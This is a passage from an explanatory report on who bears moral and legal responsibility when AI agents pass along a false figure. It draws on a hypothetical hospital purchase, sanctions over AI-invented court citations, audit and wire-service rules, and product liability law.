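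A group can also reach an outcome for which no member is individually responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility void, or a gap in a different sense from Matthias's. If three managers all vote in a secret ballot to buy the device, none of them could have prevented the purchase alone. The ballot avoids diffusion of responsibility only because it leaves no manager individually responsible.

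*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) examines such cases using the launch of US nuclear missiles, which requires an order from the President and two officers who turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles launch, all three people are responsible (diffusion), because each could have prevented it. If the President gives the order but an officer doesn't turn the key, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch (a void), because neither officer could have guaranteed a launch.

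Naumov and Tao describe an earlier result about voids, from 2018, by the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees. Braham and van Hees used a different definition of responsibility and considered groups that decide by judging several criteria. They proved that if such a group's procedure has neither voids nor a property they call fragmentation, it must be a dictatorship. Naumov and Tao's own result covers a much wider class of yes-or-no decisions, including those where agents act at the same time. They show that if everyone knows the earlier moves, a procedure has no voids exactly when it is an elected dictatorship.

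They illustrate this with a university dean who can either make an unpopular decision or leave it to a committee. Whatever the committee decides, no single member is responsible, but the dean is, because the dean could have decided otherwise. A hospital executive who could decide on a purchase but leaves it to a chain of agents is in the same position.

### What this definition of blame leaves out

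Suppose the hospital's agents can only advise the manager. If the search agent had correctly reported 2.0%, she might still have bought the device, so the agent had no strategy guaranteed to prevent the purchase. By Naumov and Tao's definition, the manager alone is responsible, despite the search agent's mistake.

That is a strange result if we want to know who is to blame. The definition leaves out how much each party contributed, whose job it was to check, and how difficult a check would have been. It also treats every agent alike, although a program, unlike a person, probably can't deserve blame. In its basic form, it doesn't depend on whether the manager knew the figure was false.

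In their paper on gaps, Naumov and Tao consider what someone must know to be responsible for an outcome. If Alice holds out two straws and Bob draws the long one, he could have avoided it by drawing the other. But blaming him would be unfair, because he didn't know which was which. To be responsible, he must also have known how to prevent the outcome.

The manager's position is slightly different. When she signed, she didn't know which device failed less often, but she may have known that she could find out. Naumov and Tao think it is natural to hold an agent responsible if she doesn't yet know what to do but knows that she will reach a point where she does. By the same reasoning, the manager is responsible for choosing the worse device if she could have opened the test report first. If nobody gave her the report or told her where to find it, she is more like Bob.

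### The nearest human

In practice, people may blame the manager whether or not she could have known. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator takes the blame for a failure she did not fully control. The operator's role is like that of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, except that she protects the technology and the organisations behind it. *Bad, mad, and cooked* adds that such operators may understand the situation but feel unable to affect it, or may not understand it at all.

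Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested how people divide responsibility between a human and an AI system. In four experiments, 1,801 participants read about a bank loan team made up of either two people or one person and an AI system. In the story, an investigation found that the team had made a mistake but did not identify which member had made it. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher numbers assigning more to the human. In some versions they imagined themselves as that human, and in others they judged another employee.

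| Mistake | Human judged | Paired with an AI | Paired with a person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (study 1) | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| Falsified finances (study 2) | Another employee | 65.6 | 51.4 | 14.2 |
| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| Excessive loans (study 3) | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| Discrimination (study 4) | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
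| Discrimination (study 4) | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

People gave the human about ten points more on average when the other team member was an AI system. They did this even when judging themselves, although people usually try to avoid blame. The seriousness of the mistake made no clear difference.

Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is that people see AI systems as less autonomous. In the second study, differences in perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point effect. But the researchers measured those perceptions after participants had assigned responsibility, so some participants may have adjusted their perceptions to fit their earlier answers. The researchers found no sign that the effect came from a threat to people's self-worth or from beliefs about whether AI has a mind.

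The participants imagined a situation and faced no real consequences, and the researchers hadn't registered their predictions in advance. The hospital's manager also differs from the loan officers because she read a finished report instead of sharing the work. Still, the experiments suggest that people can hold a person more responsible simply because her partner is a machine.

Earlier experiments found a different pattern when the human and the AI system didn't share a task. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) asked two groups of 200 people about bail decisions. Participants blamed AI systems and humans to a similar degree for the same work, but gave humans more of the kinds of responsibility that concern present and future duties. They also expected both to justify their decisions. Many people therefore expect a machine to give the kind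 of answer that, on Brandom's account, only someone who can take on a commitment can give.

### Who is to blame in the hospital?

Matthias's conditions and the idea of duties attached to a role lead to three questions about each party. Could it have known that the figure was wrong? Could it have prevented the purchase? Was checking the figure its job? The table covers only the people and companies, on the assumption that the agents can't have duties.

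| Party | Knowledge | Control | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent's developer | Knew that agents misread documents, but not that this one had | Could have tested the agent more or made it quote its source | Depends on what it promised about accuracy |
| Developers of the analyst and writer agents | Their agents never saw the test report | Little, beyond marking the figure as unverified | Calculating and writing |
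| Reviewer agent's developer | Knew what its agent could and couldn't check | Could have made the agent withhold approval without a source | Depends on what it promised "review" would include |
| Hospital | Could have learned how the agents worked together | Could have required a check or not used the system | Chose the system and the purchasing process |
| Manager | Could have known if she had the test report and time to read it | Could have refused the purchase | Approved purchases, perhaps without instructions to check figures |

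The developers of the analyst and writer agents have the best excuse, since their agents did what the hospital bought them to do. The search agent's developer is harder to judge. If it told the hospital how often its agent misreads documents, it gave the hospital a fair chance to take precautions. If the developer hid the error rate or never measured it, the developer deserves much of the blame.

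The reviewer agent's developer might deserve blame even though its agent added no error. If the developer sold the agent as a fact-checker while knowing it only compared texts with each other, the hospital had reason to think somebody had opened the test report. If the developer explained the limits clearly, whoever in the hospital treated the agent's approval as verification is at fault.

The hospital meets all three conditions more fully than any other party. But as Thompson argues, blaming only the organisation treats all its members alike, including nurses who never heard of the purchase. We would need to find the person who approved the purchasing process, and ask what she knew about the agents and whether she had the authority to change it.

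The manager's share of the blame depends on her working conditions. If she had time to check and the report linked to its sources, "the report said so" is a poor excuse. If she had too many reports to check and none of them gave sources, she could have prevented the purchase only by rejecting it without a reason or refusing to approve anything she couldn't check. In that case, most of the blame belongs to whoever gave her that workload and counted her signature as a check.

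## How do courts, auditors and newsrooms assign the duty to check?

The hospital's manager put her name to a figure that came from somebody else's work. Lawyers, auditors and editors do the same every day, and their professions have long had rules for who must check what. The rules differ mainly in how far they let a person rely on others. Fake court decisions, quotations and books generated by AI have now tested some of these rules.

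### The lawyer who signs

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers anyone who presents a document to a federal trial court. A lawyer who signs one certifies that, to the best of her knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments have a basis in existing law. She has to look into each statement, but she doesn't guarantee that it is right. If she hasn't looked into it, the judge may punish her, but no more than it takes to deter her and others like her.

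Clients rarely sign court papers, but a client who signs one takes on the same duty. In 1991, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld sanctions against a company whose president and research director had signed papers without making a reasonable inquiry.

For a citation, a reasonable inquiry means confirming that the decision exists and reading it to see whether it supports the argument. With a legal database, this usually takes minutes.

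### An outline that nobody checked

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, false citations passed from an AI tool to one law firm, then to another, and then to a judge. Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jackie Lacey in a suit against her insurer. In April 2025, Michael Wilner, a retired judge appointed by the court to handle a dispute over confidential documents, asked both sides for a short brief. This account comes from his order and the lawyers' sworn statements, filed with the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025).

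A senior partner at Ellis George was preparing for another trial, so he emailed his colleagues an outline. He had researched it partly with CoCounsel, Google Gemini and Westlaw's AI tool, but he didn't tell them that, and they didn't ask. An associate at K&L Gates wrote the draft. He checked the cases he had found himself, but not the ones in the outline. A K&L Gates partner made general comments, and Ellis George took charge of the final version and filed it.

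Each of the three later explained what he had assumed.

| Lawyer | Part in the brief | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Senior partner, Ellis George | Supplied the outline; his firm filed the brief | Somebody had checked the citations before filing |
| Associate, K&L Gates | Wrote the draft | The outline's citations had been checked before he got them |
| Partner, K&L Gates | Commented on the draft | Ellis George would check the citations before filing |

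About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. Wilner found the brief persuasive and looked up the decisions to learn more. When he couldn't confirm two of the citations, he emailed the lawyers. Within hours they sent a new version that left out those two but contained about half a dozen other AI errors. The K&L Gates partner had been confident that the problem was limited to the citations Wilner had noticed. An invented case is a reason to doubt everything else from the same source, but nobody rechecked the rest of the outline until Wilner demanded an explanation under oath.

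Wilner called it a "collective debacle" and held that the lawyers' conduct, taken together, was tantamount to bad faith. He threw out the briefs and refused Lacey the documents she wanted, though she was not at fault. He also ordered the two firms, but not Lacey, to pay $31,100: $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards the other side's costs. Each firm was liable for the full amount, so neither could avoid paying by blaming the other. He imposed no penalty on any individual lawyer because they had fully admitted their mistakes.

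### Five signatures

A document that more people sign isn't necessarily checked more. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (February 2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas ruled on two briefs that five lawyers had signed. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT to write an order in his client's favour as if it were a judge, with supporting cases, and had used the results without checking them. One of the cases supposedly came from the same Kansas court, but its case number belonged to a real social security dispute that the judge reading the brief had decided herself.

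The other four lawyers knew nothing about ChatGPT. The judge held that all five had broken Rule 11 anyway, because a lawyer can't delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry, even to an experienced colleague. She wrote that those who hadn't read the briefs could have avoided the risk simply by not signing. She set the penalties according to fault. South Carolina Lawyers Weekly reported fines of between $1,000 and $5,000, with the smallest going to the local counsel, the Kansas lawyer whom out-of-state lawyers need to file documents there.

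| Lawyer | Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the false passages | Used ChatGPT without checking | $5,000; lost permission to appear in the court; had to report himself to disciplinary authorities |
| Lead lawyer | Never read the briefs | $3,000; had to introduce checking procedures at his firm |
| Senior colleague | Never read the briefs | $3,000 |
| Local counsel | Read the briefs but didn't check the citations | $1,000 |
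| Junior associate | Made small edits; his superiors didn't expect him to review the law | None |

The lead lawyer's firm had banned AI tools, and its lawyers argued that they therefore had no reason to suspect a problem. A ban without training, enforcement or any verification procedure didn't reassure the judge, especially since it didn't bind lawyers from other firms.

The case looks like diffusion of responsibility among people, although each of the five was fully responsible in law. It doesn't show how often this happens, because courts never see the false citations that a second signer catches before filing.

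Judges agree that everyone who signs a filing has a duty to check it, but they differ over whom to punish. In a 2025 case against Walmart, eight of the nine cases cited in a set of motions were invented. Two of the three lawyers had signed without reviewing the text, according to Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations*. They had to pay $1,000 each, and the lawyer who wrote the motions had to pay $3,000. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but did not fine the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A local counsel in Kansas had to pay even though he too had received his briefs on the day they were due.

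Courts also differ on whether to penalize firms. Wilner penalized the firms but not the individuals. In 2026, Delaware's Chancery Court fined a lawyer $2,500 but did not penalize his firm (Bureau of AI, *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, 2026). In August 2026, Judge Choe-Groves (2026) only warned a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments without proper review, because the lawyer understood how serious that was.

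Clients can suffer more than their lawyers do. In February 2026, a New York federal judge ended a company's defence by entering a default order against it, after its lawyer had repeatedly filed briefs full of false citations (Mealey's, *Judge Defaults Trademark Defendant For Counsel's Repeated Citations To Fake Cases*, 2026). NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon case in which a client may have helped generate the false citations. The lawyers still had to verify them, and the court threw out their briefs without letting them file new ones.

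### Is the rule working?

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material an AI system invented. It also includes a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The worldwide total rose from 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), to 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

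The total is still growing, but more slowly. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for roughly the first half of the fourth. Courts can take months to rule on a bad brief (seven in the Kansas case), so the recent figures may still rise. Charlotin credits most of the decline to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the decline is weak evidence that lawyers check more than they used to. He also thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered.

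Many entries concern people who represented themselves, so the total doesn't measure how well lawyers obey Rule 11. In February 2026, the database listed 239 cases involving US lawyers. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) cited that figure in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, where a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500. The lawyer's brief contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements, and she gave the court evasive answers about AI. Elrod also noted that the errors had become harder to spot because they are now often false quotations from real cases.

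In 2024, Elrod's court considered a special rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used AI or that a human had checked the result. The court dropped the idea after several commenters replied that lawyers already had to file accurate documents. Other courts have since added requirements. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule under which filings must verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. A lawyer can sign such a certificate without opening any of the sources, just as someone could fill in the "source checked: yes" field in the hospital's report, but the lawyer risks a fine.

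False citations can also get past judges and arbitrators. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court cancelled a trial court's order in a case that Charlotin lists under both the prosecutor and the judge. In April, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. Later lawyers might have cited either decision in good faith.

### The auditor who leads

A large company may have subsidiaries in dozens of countries, and one audit firm often can't examine them all. Other firms audit some of the subsidiaries, and the lead auditor gives an opinion on the group's combined accounts. Like the hospital's manager, the lead auditor therefore depends on figures it didn't check itself.

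Under the international standard, ISA 600 (Revised), the lead auditor may use the other firms' work but keeps full responsibility for the opinion. It has to direct and supervise the other auditors, review their work and decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Its report must not mention them unless the law requires it, and mentioning them doesn't reduce its responsibility. The revised standard applies to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2023.

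The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the US, lets a lead auditor divide responsibility with another firm instead of supervising it. Under the board's standard AS 1206, the lead auditor must disclose the division in its report and state how much of the company the other firm audited. It must also obtain assurance that the other firm is independent and properly licensed. Investors also get the other firm's report, so they can see which firm is responsible for each part of the audit.

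The choice affects how much checking is worth the lead auditor's while. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a serious error in a subsidiary's accounts, a second review would catch half of such errors, and an undetected one would cost the lead auditor $20 million in damages and lost business. The review then saves it, on average,

0.02 × 0.5 × $20,000,000 = $200,000

so it is worth doing at any price below that. If dividing responsibility shifts nine tenths of the loss to the other firm, the saving falls to $20,000, and the lead auditor will skip many reviews that it would otherwise have done.

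The other firm, by contrast, has more reason to be careful once it answers to investors under its own name, whereas a supervised firm might count on the lead auditor to catch its mistakes. Dividing responsibility therefore works better for errors that lie entirely within one firm's part than for errors that only show up when somebody compares the parts, such as a loan that one subsidiary records and the other doesn't.

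Neither rule helps much if the underlying evidence is false. In 2003, a Cayman Islands subsidiary of the Italian dairy company Parmalat turned out not to have the €3.95 billion it supposedly held at Bank of America. Grant Thornton's Italian firm audited the subsidiary and had a letter confirming the balance, but it was forged. Deloitte's Italian firm, the lead auditor, relied on that work. The auditors had gone beyond the company's own books, as verification requires, but their evidence still came from the fraudsters.

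It is hard to tell how well these rules work when AI makes errors, because audit files, unlike court filings, are confidential. In 2025, Britain's Financial Reporting Council found that the six largest audit firms weren't formally monitoring how automated tools affected the quality of their audits. The best-known AI error at a big accounting firm was in consulting work. Deloitte's Australian firm agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee for a government report that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, the Associated Press reported. An outside academic noticed the errors after the government published the report.

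### The newspaper that repeats a story

In US libel law, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is generally liable as if she had made it first. Under this republication rule, accurately attributing the statement to another newspaper is no defence. Without the rule, anyone could avoid liability for spreading a false accusation by citing someone who had already made it.

Applied strictly, the rule would make it dangerous to print news from far away. A small newspaper can't send a reporter to check every story that it receives from an agency such as the Associated Press. In 1933, in *Layne v. Tribune Co.*, the Florida Supreme Court therefore excused a newspaper that had reprinted agency dispatches without any carelessness of its own. Other states have since adopted this wire-service defence, though not all have. It typically requires that:

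- the story came from a reputable news agency;
- the newspaper didn't know that it was false;
- nothing in the story itself should have raised doubts;
- the newspaper printed it without substantial changes.

The defence excuses the newspaper, but the agency remains liable for its own story. The duty to check thus falls on the party closest to the facts, which can check once for hundreds of newspapers. The newspaper still has to read the story with some care. If an editor adds her own conclusion, she can't rely on the agency for it. By that logic, the hospital's writer agent might have an excuse for copying 0.2%, but the analyst agent's $65,000 saving would be a new claim.

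### Ten books that don't exist

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* distributed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, ten of which didn't exist. The list credited invented novels to real authors, including *Tidewater Dreams* to Isabel Allende and *The Last Algorithm* to Andy Weir, and described their plots.

A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had produced the list with the help of AI. He told the news site 404 Media that he normally checked such material but hadn't this time. He supplied it to King Features, a Hearst company that sells articles and comics to many newspapers. King Features had a policy against using AI to create content, but the list still got through. The two newspapers then printed the supplement. The *Sun-Times* said its editors didn't usually review such sections because the paper had assumed that the outside publisher edited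 them.

Any of them could have found the mistake by searching for one of the titles. Readers found it, and the list soon became notorious on social media. 404 Media then found other articles in the supplement that quoted experts it couldn't trace. King Features stopped working with Buscaglia. Both newspapers removed the supplement from their digital editions, and the *Sun-Times* apologised and told subscribers it wouldn't charge them for the supplement.

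The republication rule hardly applied here, because it protects people's reputations, and attributing a nonexistent novel to Allende probably doesn't damage hers. No court had to decide whether the newspapers' reliance on King Features was reasonable. The penalties were embarrassment for the newspapers and lost work for the freelancer. The newspapers had treated a syndicator of puzzles and summer features like a news agency with reporters and fact-checkers, and they don't seem to have asked whether it was one.

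### Three ways to place the duty

The professions have settled on three basic arrangements, each with its own weakness.

| Arrangement | Who answers for an error | Reliance on others | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last signer (Rule 11) | Everyone who signs | Only after a reasonable inquiry of one's own | Signing can become a formality |
| Lead party (ISA 600) | The lead auditor | Allowed under supervision, but no excuse | The lead may be far from the evidence |
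| Excused reliance (wire-service defence) | The original agency | Allowed if the source is reputable and nothing looks wrong | Nobody checks if the source doesn't |

In the US, a lead auditor can divide responsibility for an audit with another firm. This is partly a case of excused reliance, since the lead auditor no longer answers for the other firm's part, but the lead auditor has to disclose the division publicly. The newspapers' readers had no such warning about the reading list.

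The best arrangement seems to depend on how hard a claim is to check. A lawyer can open a court decision as easily as the colleague who cited it, so requiring every signer to read it adds little work. A newspaper in Florida can't easily interview a witness in Washington, so it makes sense to leave that to the agency. The hospital's failure rate is fairly easy to check, provided that the manager has the test report. The reading list was also easy to check, which is why the newspapers' excuse sounds so weak.

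### Where AI agents differ

All these rules work by threatening people with a loss. The Kansas lawyer lost money and his permission to appear in the court, and he had to report himself to his licensing authorities. An agent has no licence, income or career to lose. Malenfant's experiments showed that some models respond to incentives in a game, but a fine after the event would have no effect on them. Of the Kansas penalties, only the order to introduce checking procedures has an obvious equivalent for an agent, and a person would have to carry it out. The threat therefore has to reach the companies behind the agents, which is a matter for liability law.

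Reputation doesn't carry over easily to AI agents either. The K&L Gates lawyers trusted the outline because they had worked with its author for years. Their trust was misplaced but not foolish, because a lawyer with a good record has a lot to lose. An agent can have a record of accuracy too, but its developer may replace the underlying model overnight, and an orchestrator may choose a different agent for the next task.

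In court, the opposing side also has a reason to look for mistakes, whereas nobody in the hospital's chain gains from proving the search agent wrong. In the Kansas case, Overstock's lawyers went through the other side's brief and gave the court a table of its false citations. In *Lacey*, both sides filed at the same time, so Wilner had to find the problem himself.

Checking also becomes impractical at high volume. If checking a citation takes ten minutes, checking the 27 in Lacey's brief would take four and a half hours, which two law firms had time to do. A system of agents that wrote 200 such briefs a day would need 900 hours of checking each day, or more than 110 people working eight-hour days. No signer could do that much checking, so making the last signer responsible would mostly determine whom to punish.

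An agent can look up every citation in every brief without getting tired, unlike the lawyers, who were rushed, on holiday or, in one case, caring for dying relatives. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. Such a tool can easily establish that a case doesn't exist, but it is harder to establish that a real case supports the argument. Specialised legal research tools also make errors. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in tools that look up documents before they answer.

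## Who is legally liable when a chain of AI systems delivers a false claim?

An AI agent has no money to lose, so liability has to fall on the people and companies behind it. The hospital's purchase could lead to two kinds of lawsuit. The hospital may sue the developers to recover the extra $25,000 a year it now pays for device failures, and a patient hurt by a failing device may sue the hospital, the developers or both. Courts treat these lawsuits differently because the hospital lost only money and could have protected itself by contract, while the patient was injured and never dealt with the developers.

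### Can a company blame its AI system?

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. It told him to buy a normal ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to another page of the website, where the airline stated that it gave no such refunds after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

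The tribunal rejected what it took to be Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also found that Moffatt didn't have to read the other page, because a customer has no reason to trust one part of a website more than another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a single company that had the correct answer on its own site.

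A German court reached a similar result in June 2026, in a case about the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports Google's argument that users could check the summaries themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court held Google liable anyway, because it saw the summaries as an expression of the company's own business. A hospital that buys professional software is in a weaker position than a member of the public, because a court may expect the hospital to read the warnings.

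California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law removes only that defence. The person suing still has to prove the rest of her case, and a developer can still argue that somebody else was at fault.

According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson thinks companies describe AI agents as if they were people in order to avoid liability. Ferguson, whose agency enforces US consumer protection law, told a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that audit trails show what really happened. Zweifel-Keegan concludes from this that companies will in practice need detailed logs of who authorised each task and within what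 limits.

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that no rule, statute or court decision supports these remarks. Ferguson's record also suggests he wouldn't hold developers liable for everything. In 2024, he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose software could write fake consumer reviews. He thought the maker of a tool with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the tool to break the law. On the same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do.

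Ferguson's comparison with a tool doesn't quite fit the hospital's search agent, because the agent didn't do what it was told and reported the wrong failure rate. The DoNotPay case is closer to the reviewer agent. If the reviewer's developer sold it as a fact-checker while knowing that it never opened a source, the FTC could treat that as deception, whoever made the original mistake.

An Australian parliamentary committee on AI has recommended that when AI agents carry out tasks for which a person or company would otherwise be responsible, the law must be able to hold that person or company accountable. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) summarises this proposal, which is Recommendation 22 of the final report the committee tabled on 24 November 2026. None of the committee's more than 40 recommendations is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants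 Australia to go its own way on AI*.

Recommendation 22 rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't specify which of several companies is responsible. The hospital would have been responsible for the lookup if an employee had looked up the failure rate, but if it had hired a research firm, that firm might have been. The search agent resembles both the employee and the firm, because it worked on the hospital's question but belonged to another company.

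### False claims about people

Defamation suits test more directly whether an AI company is liable for what its model writes, because the plaintiff is suing over the false statement itself. In 2023, ChatGPT told a journalist, Fred Riehl, that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon found that the claim was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the claim as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors. It also found that Walters hadn't shown negligence and had suffered no harm.

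OpenAI won the defamation case Walters v. OpenAI partly because the only person who read the false claim checked it. In a chain, the first reader may be another agent that passes the claim on without the warning about errors from the search agent's developer. A hospital manager who receives the claim might then never see that warning.

In three other lawsuits, the plaintiffs said the false claims had reached the public. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its AI had falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and Meta settled in August 2025. He then sued Google over other false statements. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, also sued Google in 2025, saying it had lost customers after an AI summary included the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing it. Both suits against Google were undecided at the end of 2025.

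These cases concern harm to reputation, which nobody in the hospital's case has suffered, so the hospital and its patients would have to rely on other parts of the law.

### The hospital's own loss

The hospital would look at its contracts first. If the search agent's developer promised a certain level of accuracy and didn't reach it, the hospital could sue for breach of contract without proving that anyone was careless. Developers rarely promise that much. They more often disclaim accuracy, tell the customer to check the results, and cap their liability, commonly at what the customer paid over the previous year. If the hospital pays $3,000 a year for the search agent, such a cap would leave $22,000 of the first year's loss uncovered.

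The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks the law gives developers too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that large technology companies can do this even though deployers often have less power and fewer resources and are not best placed to spot risks. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed liability and redress among the gaps in British AI regulation.

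If the orchestrator chose the search agent on its own, the hospital may not have a contract with the agent's developer. It would then have to sue for negligence (a failure to take reasonable care). US courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, partly because one careless statement can cost an unlimited number of people money. But many states make an exception for a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business. The hospital would have to show that the developer was careless and meant the information for a limited group that included the hospital, and that the hospital was justified in relying on the figure.

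One misread document doesn't prove that the developer was careless. A court would want to know how the developer had tested the agent, what error rate it had found and whether it had told its customers. The developer would argue that the manager could have opened the test report in a minute. Depending on the state, that argument might reduce the hospital's compensation or defeat its lawsuit.

The developers of the analyst and writer agents face little legal risk. The reviewer agent's developer is at risk if it promised to compare figures with their sources. A fifth company may have trained the language model inside the search agent. It would argue that it sold a general-purpose model, and that the search agent's developer chose to use it on test reports without making it quote the passage it had read.

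### An injured patient

Liability caps in the hospital's contracts don't bind a patient who never agreed to them. If she sues for negligence, she has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury.

The duty is clearest for the hospital. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, for example, held in 1991 that hospitals must take reasonable care to provide safe and adequate equipment. Whether the hospital breached that duty depends on what a reasonable hospital would have done. In a well-known 1947 opinion, the US judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

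*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose the search agent misreads one report in a hundred, and each misreading leads to $50,000 in injuries. The expected harm is 0.01 × $50,000 = $500 per report, while opening the test report takes perhaps a dollar's worth of the manager's time. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, but on these figures the hospital looks careless. Showing that other hospitals don't check either wouldn't be a sufficient defense, since a whole industry can be careless.

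Causation is harder to prove. If 1,000 patients a year receive the new device, about 20 devices will fail instead of 15. A patient whose device failed has to show that she would probably have avoided the injury if the hospital had kept the old one. If failures come from random manufacturing faults, she can show this easily, because the old device would have worked 98.5% of the time. But if failures depend on the patients' own bodies, and everyone for whom the old device would have failed is among the 20, then 15 of them would have been injured anyway. Each of the 20 has only a one in four chance of having been harmed by the switch. Courts usually require a chance of more than one in two, so all 20 could lose, although the switch injured five of them.

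The patient could also sue the developers, but they would argue that they owed no duty to somebody so far removed from their software. The hospital's decision to buy the device doesn't automatically protect the developers, because a developer that sells software to guide purchases can foresee that a customer will act on a wrong figure.

Agency law helps the patient hold the hospital liable. An agent is a person or company that acts on somebody else's behalf and under their control, and an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The hospital therefore has to pay for the manager's negligence, and the patient has little reason to sue the manager herself. Software can't be an agent in this sense because it isn't a legal person. Its developers are usually independent contractors, and a customer isn't normally liable for a contractor's negligence, though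 a hospital remains responsible for some duties to its patients even when it hires a contractor to perform them.

### Is a false figure a defective product?

Under product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. That would help the patient, but courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A US federal appeals court decided that the book's contents were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to investigate their accuracy.

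The court distinguished the mushroom encyclopedia from aviation charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical instruments. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. An agent that extracts figures from documents is arguably more like a chart than an encyclopedia.

The EU's highest court decided a similar case in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

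Since then, the EU has revised its Product Liability Directive to expressly cover software, including AI. Under its introductory recitals, however, information is not a product. The search agent's developer would argue that the 0.2% figure is information, while the patient would argue that the software malfunctioned because it had the test report and misread it. Her argument seems better, since the agent failed at the task it was built for, whereas the newspaper's only fault was its content. Courts have not yet settled the question.

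The revised directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products generally stay under the 1985 rules. The revised directive covers only damage to people, so the hospital couldn't use it to recover its $25,000 a year.

Under the directive, an injured patient can sue the manufacturer of the whole system, the manufacturer of a defective component, or both. If several companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it, and no contract can exclude that liability to her. The companies can then claim money from each other, though the system's manufacturer can agree by contract to waive its claim against a small company that makes a software component. If the orchestrator selected the search agent during the task, the companies would probably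 dispute whether the agent was a component under the system manufacturer's control.

The patient can also ask the court to make a manufacturer disclose evidence. According to an article on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, she needs only a plausible claim. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose what the court orders, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove either presumption.

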